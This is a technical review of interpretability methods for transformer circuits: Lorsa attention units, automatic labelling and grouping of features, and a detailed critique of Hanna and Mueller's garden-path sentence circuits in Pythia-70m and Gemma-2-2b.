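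The heads are also often hard to interpret. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a head, like a neuron, can do several unrelated jobs, and that one job can be spread over several heads. They replace the heads with Lorsa, which learns to reproduce an attention layer's output, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. Lorsa uses thousands of small units, each of which writes in a single direction, and few of them are active at once. In Pythia-160m, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 are active per token. About a quarter of the units combined the work of several original heads.

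He et al. used a language model to rate how easily Lorsa units could be described. In 24 comparisons with SAE features, Lorsa units scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the rest. Each unit has a simple output, but the rule that decides where it attends uses 64 dimensions in Pythia-160m, because performance dropped when the researchers used fewer. A unit's label may therefore describe what it moves without explaining why it attends to one word rather than another.

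By April 2026, Neuronpedia could generate graphs from "complete replacement models", which combine transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsa units for attention (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed these models, and the site offers them for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each attention unit in a graph has its own node, and selecting it shows the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention from one position to another. For an ambiguous sentence, a user could look up which features made "bill" attend to "signed".

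*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable components. Attention is high when a query and a key align within one of these components.

A more drastic option, described in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), is to train GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections become inactive. Accounting for 90% of the influence between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the original. The retrained model's graphs are much easier to read, but a researcher would still have to check that it resolves ambiguous sentences in the same way as the original GPT-2.

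## How are the features in a circuit labelled and sorted into groups?

The methods for finding circuits identify features only by number. Feature 14907 in layer 4 of Pythia-70m may have a large effect on the choice between a comma and "was", but researchers can't tell from that what the feature responds to. Before they can claim that "the subject detectors favour 'was'", they have to name each feature and decide which ones belong together. In the garden-path research, they did both by hand. Three newer methods automate some or all of this work, but their developers tested them mainly on factual questions.

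### Naming features by hand

To name a feature, researchers run the model and its SAE over a large collection of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and read the passages where it is most active. Neuronpedia shows these passages with the active tokens highlighted, next to the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. Hanna and Mueller named all the features in their two garden-path circuits this way, 65 in the NP/Z circuit and 155 in the NP/S circuit. Feature 14907 is active wherever the words so far would allow a subordinate clause to end. In "After the politician signed the bill", the clause ends at "bill" in the garden-path reading and at "signed" in the other, so this label connects the feature to the choice between readings.

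Ameisen and colleagues found it easiest to label features in early layers that respond to particular words and features in late layers that promote particular next words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labelling them may also require looking at which other features they connect to. The team sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable.

Some features cannot be labelled. Hanna and Mueller found several that were active seemingly at random or on almost any text. These features affected the model's predictions, but not in a consistent direction. The researchers left them out of their analysis, so their conclusions about groups of features apply only to the part of the circuit they could label.

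The passages that activate a feature most strongly can also be a poor guide to what it does in a particular sentence. In their graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues grouped one feature with the Michael Jordan features even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A label based only on its top passages would not have explained its role in the graph.

### Building supernodes

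Whether features play the same role, and so belong in one supernode, depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group" and found three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. They merged the three because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features promote the same later features. In a prompt about computers, the researchers might have had reason to keep the features separate.

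Researchers can group features that respond to similar text, promote similar outputs or have similar links. Which similarity they use depends on the claim they want to make. Ameisen and colleagues generally also want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by output direction or by links, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

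In *circuit-tracer*, users pin the important nodes of a graph, group them and name the groups. Hanna and colleagues did this for "The keys on the cabinet", where the model has to predict "are" and one of the features responds to the ends of plural subjects. They say labelling and grouping are still highly manual. A full graph can take an experienced researcher one to two hours, so comparing hundreds of ambiguous sentences is impractical.

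### Probe prompting

Probe prompting, first released in November 2025, groups features by how they respond to a few specially written sentences. In the current version, Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start from an attribution graph for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model lists the concepts involved and writes four or five probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The pipeline then measures every feature's activation on each probe and applies fixed rules to assign one of four roles:

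- A dictionary feature peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes.
- A concept feature peaks on several related words.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the sentence.
- A "say X" feature peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" and comes from layer 7 or later.

Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. One feature was only weakly active on the original prompt, where it peaked on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. Across the probes, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each time shortly before "capital", so the pipeline named it "Say (capital)".

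For the Dallas prompt, the pipeline sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, which carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output. A human-made version with 21 features in five groups carried 30%, but a higher percentage is easier to reach with more features.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota to see whether the model would name Minnesota's capital instead of Indiana's. They compared the results with those from changing random features in the same layers and from changing the most influential features regardless of label.

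| Task | Pairs tested | Swaps with supernodes | Swaps with random features | Swaps with most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernode column counts a pair as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked. With all three groups (city, state and capital) at the default strength, only about 31% of the state swaps succeeded. The comparison with human-made groups is more direct but small. Those groups existed only for the answer Austin, and with that target the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human-made ones for 38.

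### ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group components by what activates them and what they do to the output, without naming them first. They work with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder features, though the method can handle either. Each neuron gets an attribution profile made of two lists:

input attributionᵢ = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contributionⱼ = a · ∂zⱼ/∂a

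Here a is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the embedding of token i in the prompt, and zⱼ is the logit of a possible next token j. The first list shows how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and the second shows how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each likely next token. The first list reveals the influence of distant words, which highlighted tokens can miss. Beyond the first three layers of Llama, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain why a neuron was active.

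The similarity of two neurons combines r, the similarity of their input lists, with s, the similarity of their output lists. Negative values count as zero:

similarity = 2rs / (r + s)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "bill" (r = 0.9), but one promotes the comma and the other promotes "was" (s = −0.3). An ordinary average gives them a similarity of 0.3, whereas this formula gives 0. ADAG averages the similarities over many prompts and then runs a clustering algorithm. The researcher chooses the number of groups. With 64 groups on the state-capital task, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a simpler clustering algorithm.

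One language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's profile from each description. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values. On eight groups that people had assembled, the automatic descriptions of inputs did about as well as a human expert's (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). The automatic descriptions of outputs did better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65), but ADAG could choose the best of 20 attempts.

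The complete pipeline found a group and labelled it "Dallas Texas". When Arora and colleagues switched this group off, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%. They also studied a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, but also made more answers incoherent.

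### Grouping by a language model

In the simplest pipeline, a language model does both the labelling and the grouping. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. For each feature, the model receives five passages that activate the feature and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, and writes a short description. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the others in batches of 50, and finally merges or removes groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about 5 cents, and annotating a graph of 585 features costs about 60 cents.

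Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline's results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one member of a group from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 93.4% for automatic ones. The automatic figure was 80.8% when the pipeline used only the 50 most influential features and its groups were closer in size to the human ones. This test favours the pipeline because it had sorted the features by their descriptions, whereas people could also consult the graph. In a second test, the language model had to recognise passages that activate a group's features, and it scored nearly the same for human groups (81.8%) and automatic ones (83.2%).

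The pipeline also worked on two-step questions about capitals. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first retrieve "Texas" and then "Austin". Across 100 such prompts, half about US states and half about other countries, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97. It overlooked a relevant feature in two of the other three, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no relevant features. Suppressing the supernodes it found made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

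### Do the automatic methods work for grammar?

Hanna and Mueller labelled their features by hand because they found language models to be poor annotators of syntactic features. They mention this only in a footnote, without figures or an explanation. It is probably because passages that activate a syntactic feature may share no topic or vocabulary. For example, one feature in their circuits responds to objects and to nouns in prepositional phrases. The passages that activate it most strongly include one about Justin Trudeau and Canada Day and another about someone leaving a hotel after midnight. A labeller looking for a shared topic could easily settle on travel or Canada and miss the grammar.

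None of the newer pipelines has been shown to overcome this problem. Birardi and Paulo tested theirs only on two-step factual recall, which they list as a limitation. Arora and colleagues tested theirs on state capitals, medical advice and addition. Patel and colleagues included four grammatical prompts among their 15 comparison graphs: "The guitarist knew the song", "The keys on the cabinet", and two about a girl or girls "that the teacher sees". But they report only averages over all 15, and the eight graphs they show next to the human versions are about sports, seasons, currencies and languages.

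Their instructions also discourage grammatical labels. They ask GPT-5 mini to avoid terms such as "syntactic" and "noun phrase", and they call sentence-level grammar "mostly pointless" unless the prompt is about it. In the final pass, a rule headed "GRAMMAR KILL" removes any group named after a syntactic role. This rule makes sense for a question about Dallas, where features for prepositions would clutter the graph, but in a graph of "The guitarist knew the song" it would probably remove the subject and object groups that distinguish the readings.

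Patel and colleagues also instruct the model to assume that every word in the prompt has only one active sense, which would cause trouble with ambiguous words. If the features for another sense form groups, the final pass merges them under a name such as "bank (general)". In a sentence where "bank" could mean either a riverbank or a financial institution, the pipeline would have to treat one of those senses as irrelevant.

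Probe prompting has a different weakness. It names most features after content words, even those that peak on function words. An object detector and a subject detector that both peaked most strongly on "bill" could therefore both be named "bill". If the rules also gave them the same role, they would be grouped into one supernode, although they support opposite readings. The method also depends on a list of English function words, and it failed on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French function words.

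ADAG looks the most promising for garden-path sentences because it groups neurons by their effects rather than their names. A researcher could include both the comma and "was" among the outputs, and neurons that favour different readings would tend to fall into different groups. However, the method leaves out how a neuron changes where the model attends, and its descriptions could still miss what the neurons in a group have in common grammatically.

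Groups of features can score well on the existing tests even when their names don't describe a mechanism. Patel and colleagues also ran their pipeline on addition, which earlier studies had found to involve one path for exact digits and another for the approximate size of the answer. Only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to digits, symbols or numbers in general. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the language model picked the right group member 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Groups based on vocabulary could pass the same test on a garden-path sentence without revealing anything about its structure.

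### What changing a whole group can establish

Removing a whole group can reveal the importance of features that get low scores individually because others in the group can compensate for their loss. Changing a group also tests its label. If the features are subject detectors, activating them at "bill" should make "was" more likely, even with the sentence unchanged. When Hanna and Mueller activated the subject detectors and made matching changes to their other groups, the model's preferred reading changed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

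Replacing one group of features with another can provide more specific evidence. In a Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. If the Texas features were only needed for answering questions about capitals in general, removing them could have lowered the probability of "Austin", but this would not explain why the new answer was California's capital. The researchers had to multiply the Texas activations by −4 and the California activations by 10, so the experiment shows what the features can do at values well outside their usual range.

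A drop in the probability of the original answer is weak evidence by itself. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer even more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. Tests on garden-path sentences should therefore check both that the comma becomes less likely and that "was" becomes more likely.

Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that a group's label is right. One of ADAG's groups in the medical experiment was labelled "urgent medication reminders", and switching it off stopped the harmful answers. But Arora and colleagues concluded that the group seemed to handle following instructions in general. Birardi and Paulo asked a model about the founder of the company behind Windows and tried to make it answer with the founder of Oculus, Palmer Luckey. They amplified a group labelled as company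 features, but the model produced "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. They suspect that the group represented the product more than the company.

A group that mixes features favouring the comma with features favouring "was" can also hide their effects, which may cancel out and make the group look irrelevant. The same feature can support different readings at different words. An end-of-clause detector favours "was" if it is active at "signed" and the comma if it is active at "bill", so Hanna and Mueller turned these detectors on at the verb and off at the final noun. Patel and colleagues' pipeline groups features without regard to their position in the sentence, so it could put both occurrences in the same supernode.

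## Which features decide between the readings of a garden-path sentence?

The features that Hanna and Mueller labelled by hand come from an experiment on how models continue garden-path sentences. They wanted to know whether a model relies on grammatical features or on shallow heuristics, rules of thumb about surface words. For example, a model might learn that a comma usually appears within the first few words of a sentence that begins with "After". That rule would make a comma likely after "After the politician signed the bill" even if nothing in the model represented "the bill" as an object.

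Hanna and Mueller found features that detect subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. These features push the prediction in the direction expected from their labels, and changing them together reverses the model's preference. But many influential features have no obvious connection to either reading, and the circuits reproduce the full model's preference poorly.

### The sentences and the models

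The experiment uses 72 garden-path sentences, 24 each of the NP/Z, NP/S and MV/RR types. They come from a benchmark of reading times that Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) collected from 2,000 people for *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. To choose verbs, Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus of American English for real examples of the less expected structure. For "moved", they found "Before the cousins moved it was a different story", which has no comma after the verb. They also revised the sentences over several rounds until people rated the plausibility of the unambiguous versions above 5 out of 7 on average. The structures are therefore unusual but acceptable. The 24 NP/Z sentences share only 12 verbs, as do the 24 NP/S sentences, so the vocabulary is narrower than the number of sentences suggests.

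Hanna and Mueller cut each sentence off before the deciding word and edited the beginnings to the same length. They then wrote two unambiguous versions of each by changing the verb:

| Type | Ambiguous beginning | Verb that allows only the garden-path reading | Verb that allows only the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | rejected | arrived |
| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | wrote | said |
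| MV/RR | The woman brought the mail | moved | shown |

A comma after "signed" would also have removed the ambiguity, but it would have added a token and shifted every later word by one position. Changing the verb instead produces "After the politician arrived the bill", which reads strangely because most writers would put a comma after "arrived".

Hanna and Mueller ran the experiment on Pythia-70m and on Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 30 times as many parameters. They chose these two very small models because SAEs for them were already publicly available. Most of the detailed analysis concerns Pythia.

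### Which continuation the models prefer

The verb changes both models' predictions. Pythia gave more probability to the comma and less to "was" when "rejected" replaced "signed", and the probabilities moved the other way when "arrived" replaced it. The same pattern held for the other two sentence types.

Given the ambiguous beginnings, Pythia and Gemma both preferred the comma to "was" for NP/Z sentences, but preferred "was" to the full stop for NP/S sentences. Hanna and Mueller point out that this difference matches earlier findings that people have less trouble with the unexpected continuation in NP/S sentences than in NP/Z sentences.

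The strict definition of a garden-path sentence requires the wrong structure to be more likely at first. Given the NP/S result, "The guitarist knew the song was too long" meets this definition for most human readers but not for either model. The term "garden-path reading" still refers to the reading in which the song is what the guitarist knew.

Pythia also handled one of the unambiguous versions badly. After "After the politician arrived the bill", a comma makes little sense, because "arrived" can't take an object. Yet with verbs like "arrived", Pythia on average gave the comma and "was" about equal probability. Hanna and Mueller think this is because such sentences rarely appear without a comma after the verb, and they report that the models prefer "was" when a comma follows the verb. A shallow heuristic would produce the same result. If Pythia raises the probability of a comma near the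 end of any opening that starts with "After", part of the comma's probability would not depend on the verb.

They dropped the main verb/reduced relative (MV/RR) sentences because both test continuations, "was" and the full stop, were improbable. The problem was worse in Pythia than in Gemma, which at least gave "was" a higher probability than the full stop after beginnings such as "The woman shown the mail", where only the relative-clause reading is possible.

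### The route from words to grammatical roles

The great majority of the features in Pythia's two circuits (65 for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S) are word detectors in the embeddings or first two layers, each active on one specific word. A few early features are slightly more general and respond to nouns or past-tense verbs.

Hanna and Mueller sorted the NP/Z features by hand into groups and drew a simplified circuit for "After the politician signed the bill". Between the word detectors and the last layers, the circuit has features for past-tense transitive verbs, which fit "signed", and several groups of features for the word "the". One group responds to "the" inside subordinate clauses, one to "the" before objects, and one to "the" before subjects. The model has not yet received the next noun when it processes "the", so a feature for "the" before objects must reflect a prediction based on the words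 so far. This means the model begins choosing a reading before it receives "bill".

The last layers contain detectors for object nouns, subject nouns and the ends of subordinate clauses, which correspond directly to the two readings. As their labels suggest, object detectors favour the comma and subject detectors favour "was".

Hanna and Mueller define their measure as the probability of the comma minus that of "was", so a feature that supports the comma should have a positive score. In their text and diagrams, however, features that support "was" have positive scores. It is therefore safer to describe each feature by the continuation it supports than by the sign of its score.

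Three of the features in the later layers show how closely a label can match a reading:

| Feature | Active on | Connection to the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 4/14907 | Possible ends of subordinate clauses | In NP/Z sentences, the clause ends at "bill" in the garden-path reading and at "signed" in the other |
| 3/835 | Subjects of clauses that depend on another verb | In NP/S sentences, favours reading "the song" as the start of a new clause |
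| 4/8505 | Objects and nouns in prepositional phrases | In both types, favours the garden-path reading |

In a feature name such as 3/835, the first number is the layer, counting from 0, and the second is the feature's place in the SAE's dictionary. Feature 3/835 responds to a passage that contains "determine if a complaint has merit", where "a complaint" is the subject of the clause that follows "determine". "The song" has the same role in "The guitarist knew the song was too long".

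Feature 4/8505 covers nouns after prepositions as well as objects of verbs, two groups that grammar often treats alike. English uses "him" instead of "he" in both positions ("saw him", "with him"), and many languages mark such nouns with the accusative case. Hanna and Mueller take the feature as a hint that Pythia has learned a general category of this kind, even though English nouns don't change their form to show it.

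The NP/S circuit has a similar layout. Its simplified version includes 14 features for subject nouns, 9 for object nouns and 5 for verbs that can take a clause, such as "knew". In both models, the NP/Z circuit has a larger share of features that favour the garden-path reading than the NP/S circuit does. This fits the models' preferences, although the number of features favouring each reading doesn't show how strongly each feature acts.

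Gemma's circuits have 182 features for NP/Z and 179 for NP/S. For Gemma, Hanna and Mueller raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.12 so that the circuits would be small enough to label. Word-level features again dominate the early layers, and features sensitive to grammar are more common in the later ones.

### Grammar or shallow cues?

Feature 0/8234 is active only on the word "the". Both readings of "After the politician signed the bill" contain "the" in the same places, so the word shouldn't favour either reading. Yet the feature scored high enough to be included in the circuit. Many other influential features are active near the start of the sentence, before any word that could separate the readings. Hanna and Mueller count such features as evidence that models rely on spurious cues alongside grammatical ones.

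Some of this evidence for shortcuts is weaker than it looks, because a feature's indirect effect includes everything it does through later features, and a model can't detect an object without first detecting words. Suppose that the "the" detector helps to activate the feature for "the" before objects, which helps to activate an object detector at "bill". The "the" detector would then have a high indirect effect even if the model used no shortcuts, because switching it off would remove information that a grammatical computation uses.

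Early words can also be relevant in ways that a purely grammatical analysis would miss. Politicians often sign bills, so "politician" makes the object reading more plausible. Constraint-based theories hold that human readers use this kind of information, along with how often each verb takes an object. A feature for "politician" that favours the comma might therefore reflect sensible use of context. A direct influence from "the" is harder to justify.

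Hanna and Mueller's scores for single features cannot distinguish the two possibilities, but an experiment could. A researcher would switch off the "the" detector while holding the subject, object and clause-end features at their usual values. If the model's preference still changed, the detector would be affecting it without going through those known grammatical features, as a shallow heuristic would. If the preference stayed the same, the detector would only be an input to those features.

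There is better evidence that the later features carry grammatical information. Hanna and Mueller also searched for the SAE features that most influenced a probe's judgement about whether the final noun depends on the verb, taking as many features from each layer as the circuit had. In layers 3 and 4, these included 35–45% of the circuit's features, whereas a random selection would have included almost none. The probe was trained on parse labels and the circuit search used next-word probabilities, so the two methods would probably not have picked out so many of the same features unless those features distinguish sentence structures. The overlap was higher in the embeddings, at 60–80%, but this is less informative because both methods depend on which words are present.

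*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) had already explored the idea that models use grammatical information in such sentences. The researchers used probes to predict which continuation of an ambiguous beginning a model prefers, and to intervene on the model's internal states. Their method relies on the assumption that the model tracks structure the way a particular kind of parser does, which Hanna and Mueller consider unlikely. Using SAE features doesn't require that assumption. Researchers find the influential features first and interpret them afterwards, so they can also find features with no grammatical meaning.

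### Reversing the preference

A high score suggests that removing a feature would change the prediction, but it doesn't show that the feature's label is right. To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller clamped whole groups of features, which means holding them at a fixed value while the model processes the sentence. They tried to produce the reading that the model normally disfavours. For Pythia, they used these settings:

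| | NP/Z | NP/S |
|---|---|---|
| Usual preference | Comma | "was" |
| Subject detectors at the final noun | 2.0 | 0 |
| Object detectors at the final noun | 0 | 2.0 |
| Third group | Clause-end detectors: 2.0 at the verb, 0 at the final noun | Detectors of verbs that take a clause: 0 |
| Preference after the change | "was" | Full stop |

In "After the politician signed the bill", these settings mark "bill" as a subject and end the opening clause at "signed". On average, "was" then became more likely than the comma. The opposite settings for NP/S sentences made the full stop more likely than "was". As a control, Hanna and Mueller clamped three random groups of features, the same size as the original groups, and the preferences stayed about the same.

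Hanna and Mueller repeated the test on Gemma with a value of 100 instead of 2.0, because activations in Gemma's SAEs are much larger. For NP/Z sentences, turning the subject detectors up and the object detectors off again made "was" more likely than the comma. The NP/S result is less convincing. The probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, and the probability of "was" fell to 0.000000001. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but together they have less than half a percent of the total probability. The intervention clearly suppressed "was", but Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that some other continuation has probably become more likely than either.

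The random control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would reverse the preference. But it is a weak control, because most random features have little influence on the comma or "was", whereas the labelled features came from a search for features that influence this contrast. Turning up a feature that favours "was" should make "was" more likely whether or not the feature detects subjects. Birardi and Paulo used a stronger control in their experiments on factual questions, where they also changed the most influential features regardless of label. The equivalent in the garden-path experiment would be to clamp influential features that have no grammatical label, such as the "the" detector.

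The clamped values were also high. On the ambiguous sentences, the labelled features for each reading had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41 in Pythia, so a value of 2.0 is about five to seven times the average. Part of that gap exists because the average includes cases where a feature was off. Still, the features may have a larger effect when clamped this high than they do in ordinary processing. The test also changed several groups at once, so it doesn't show whether the subject detectors, the object detectors or the third group caused most of the effect. Turning on the clause-end detectors alone, first at "signed" and then at "bill", would show whether their position matters in the way their label implies.

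### How large was the larger test?

Hanna and Mueller found the circuits with a small set of sentences that they had edited to equal length. To check whether the result generalises, they repeated the Pythia interventions on Huang and colleagues' full benchmark. These sentences could differ in length because they only had to locate the verb and the final noun in each one. They report 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences. The interventions again reversed both preferences, and intervening on random features again had little effect.

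These figures are probably the number of trials, in each of which one participant read one sentence, and not the number of different sentences. Huang and colleagues wrote only 24 items for each garden-path type. Each of their 2,000 participants read four items in each condition, which gives 8,000 trials per condition before exclusions, very close to the reported totals. Hanna and Mueller's code uses a file from this benchmark for the larger test. If the file has one row per trial, Pythia processed each sentence hundreds of times.

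Repeating a sentence adds no information, because a model gives the same probabilities every time, but it would make the statistical uncertainty look tiny. Hanna and Mueller report error bars too small to see. The test would still show that the interventions work on the benchmark's original wording, without the edits that made the sentences equal in length, but not that they work on thousands of new sentences with new verbs. The original 72 sentences also come from this benchmark.

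### How much of the preference do the circuits reproduce?

The most serious objection is that none of the four circuits has a faithfulness score close to 1, which is the full model's own score:

| Model | Sentence type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

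The three low scores mean the circuits recover 7% to 23% of what the full model's features contribute. Hanna and Mueller tested the circuits on the same sentences they had used to find them, not on new ones. They also left the earliest layers intact (the embeddings and layer 0 in Pythia, layers 0 to 2 in Gemma).

Hanna and Mueller attribute the low scores to missing features. When they lowered the threshold, faithfulness generally moved towards 1, but slowly and with some reversals. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, far too many to label by hand. They describe Pythia's 0.20 as similar to the scores that Marks and colleagues obtained for subject–verb agreement.

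The score of 3.48 needs a different explanation. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit lacks many features that favour the garden-path reading, which would leave the features for "was" with too little opposition. But this works only if the model's features, taken together, push it towards "was" compared with the fully ablated model. In an invented example, the ablated model favours the comma by 3 logits and the full model favours it by 2. The features have a combined effect of 1 logit towards "was". A circuit that lacks the comma's supporters might push 3.48 logits towards "was" and end up preferring "was" by 0.48:

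(−0.48 − 3) / (2 − 3) = 3.48

The explanation is possible, because commas are so common that an ablated model might well favour them. But if the ablated model had no preference, the missing features would have to favour "was". Hanna and Mueller don't report the ablated model's preference, so their explanation is a guess. The example also shows that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when it and the full model favour opposite continuations.

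Averaging the ratios of individual sentences may also have inflated the score. Suppose the full model's features contribute 2.0, 2.0 and 0.1 logits on three sentences, and the circuit contributes 1.0 on each. The ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 10, and their mean is 3.67. Dividing the circuit's total by the full model's total gives 3.0 / 4.1 = 0.73, which describes this circuit more fairly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the second calculation. It also tests how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed, a score that Hanna and Mueller don't report.

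Faithfulness also depends on how the experimenter removes the other features. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines a GPT-2 circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. The circuit's faithfulness score depended on whether the researchers ablated nodes or links, which replacement values they used, and whether they treated the same component at different words as separate. The score was also consistently higher for one order of the two names than for the other. If Hanna and Mueller had replaced the other features with their average values instead of zero, the same 65 or 155 features might have had different scores.

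Poor faithfulness is a common problem for circuits with very small parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tries to avoid this by studying models whose weights are mostly zero, so each part connects to few others. Its circuits are more faithful than earlier ones of similar detail, but still "by no means maximally faithful". They also fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which checks whether a description captures everything that matters about a component. If a feature in the garden-path circuit only marks objects, a researcher should be able to replace its activation at "bill" with its activation at any other object without changing the prediction. Hanna and Mueller's interventions set the same high value everywhere, so they don't test this.

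The low faithfulness scores are consistent with the successful interventions. The interventions show that a few groups of features can override the model's usual preference in the direction expected from their labels. The scores show that these features and the rest of the circuit don't produce that preference by themselves. Hundreds of weaker, unlabelled features also contribute to it. Together, the results support the conclusion that Pythia has features for subjects, objects and clause ends, and that these can affect its choice. They don't establish how much of the choice is due to grammar and how much to shallow cues, because the unlabelled features could shift the balance toward either.

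### One word as the measure of a reading

All these results depend on treating the comma or full stop as a sign of one reading and "was" as a sign of the other. Hanna and Mueller chose this method because asking a model directly how it understands a sentence would also test its ability to answer questions, which small models often lack. They tried sets of words in early trials, but the results didn't change because their chosen words were already the most likely ones.

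Deciding which words belong in a set is also hard. "Is", "does", "should" and "could" can stand in for "was", but many past-tense verbs can't, because they fit both readings. After "The guitarist knew the song", the word "played" might begin "played too slowly", which makes "the song" a subject, or "played at the wedding", which could describe the song and leave it as the object of "knew".

But their figures for Gemma raise doubts about using the full stop to measure the object reading in NP/S sentences. Its average probability before the intervention was only 5 in a million, so it can't have been among the most likely continuations. A sentence such as "The guitarist knew the song" can also continue with "well", "by heart" or "and", which all fit the object reading, but the experiment doesn't count them towards it. Gemma may therefore give "was" a higher probability than the full stop only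 because it predicts that the sentence will go on. The comma is a better measure in NP/Z sentences, because an opening clause that ends at "bill" normally needs a comma before the main clause.

A circuit could include a feature that makes sentences longer. That feature would lower the probability of the full stop and so look like a feature for the clause reading, even though it has no connection to the grammar of "knew". To exclude such features, a researcher could check whether the features that favour "was" also favour other verbs in the same position and suppress continuations such as "well".

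### Links that nobody has tested

The circuit diagrams also show links between features. These suggest that word detectors feed into verb and noun features, which then feed into detectors for grammatical roles. Hanna and Mueller tested groups of features but not the links, so a link could mean that a later feature activates only when several earlier ones are active together, when any one of them is active, or when one is inactive.

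Similar lines in a circuit diagram could represent different ways of choosing between the readings. Suppose that an object detector at "bill" receives input from a feature for transitive verbs and from a feature for "the" before objects. If the detector needs both inputs, removing either feature should switch it off. If it needs only one, the experimenter would have to remove both features to switch it off. If a clause-end feature at "signed" suppresses the detector, removing the clause-end feature should make the detector more active.

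Links between SAE features can also be misleading. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a GPT-2 feature circuit in which a layer 9 feature combines the concepts of two layer 8 features, while other features drop some of the concepts they receive. One path runs from a feature about eating to one about being hungry, the reverse of the usual order of events, and other paths reflect spurious correlations in the text. A path from "signed" to an object detector might likewise reflect how often signing and bills occur together rather than any analysis of the sentence's structure. A researcher could test this by changing only the verb feature and measuring how the object detector at "bill" responds, then repeating the test with verbs and nouns that rarely occur together.

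## Does the model hold one reading or several at once?

Pythia's circuits contain features for both readings of "After the politician signed the bill", but each circuit is an average over 24 sentences. The model might have both readings available in every sentence, or it might settle on the object reading in some sentences and the subject reading in others. The averages could look much the same in either case.

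Some researchers look inside the model for features or parses that support competing readings. Others ask whether the number of parses a model keeps could explain why its surprisal rises too little on garden-path sentences to account for how much they slow people down.

### Why the probabilities don't settle it

A transformer gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, including tokens that would make no sense. "Was" would therefore get some probability after "bill" even if the model represented "the bill" only as an object. A model could also learn to predict "was" simply because the words "the bill was" often appear together.

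Timkey and colleagues write the probability of the next word w as a weighted average over the structures s that fit the context C:

p(w | C) = Σₛ p(w | s, C) · p(s | C)

A model can give the same output whether it holds both readings or only one. Suppose it gives "was" a probability of 0.05. It might put a weight of 10% on the subject reading and 90% on the object reading, and give "was" a probability of 0.5 under the first and 0 under the second. Or it might hold only the object reading and still give "was" a probability of 0.05, even though the word would be ungrammatical under that reading.

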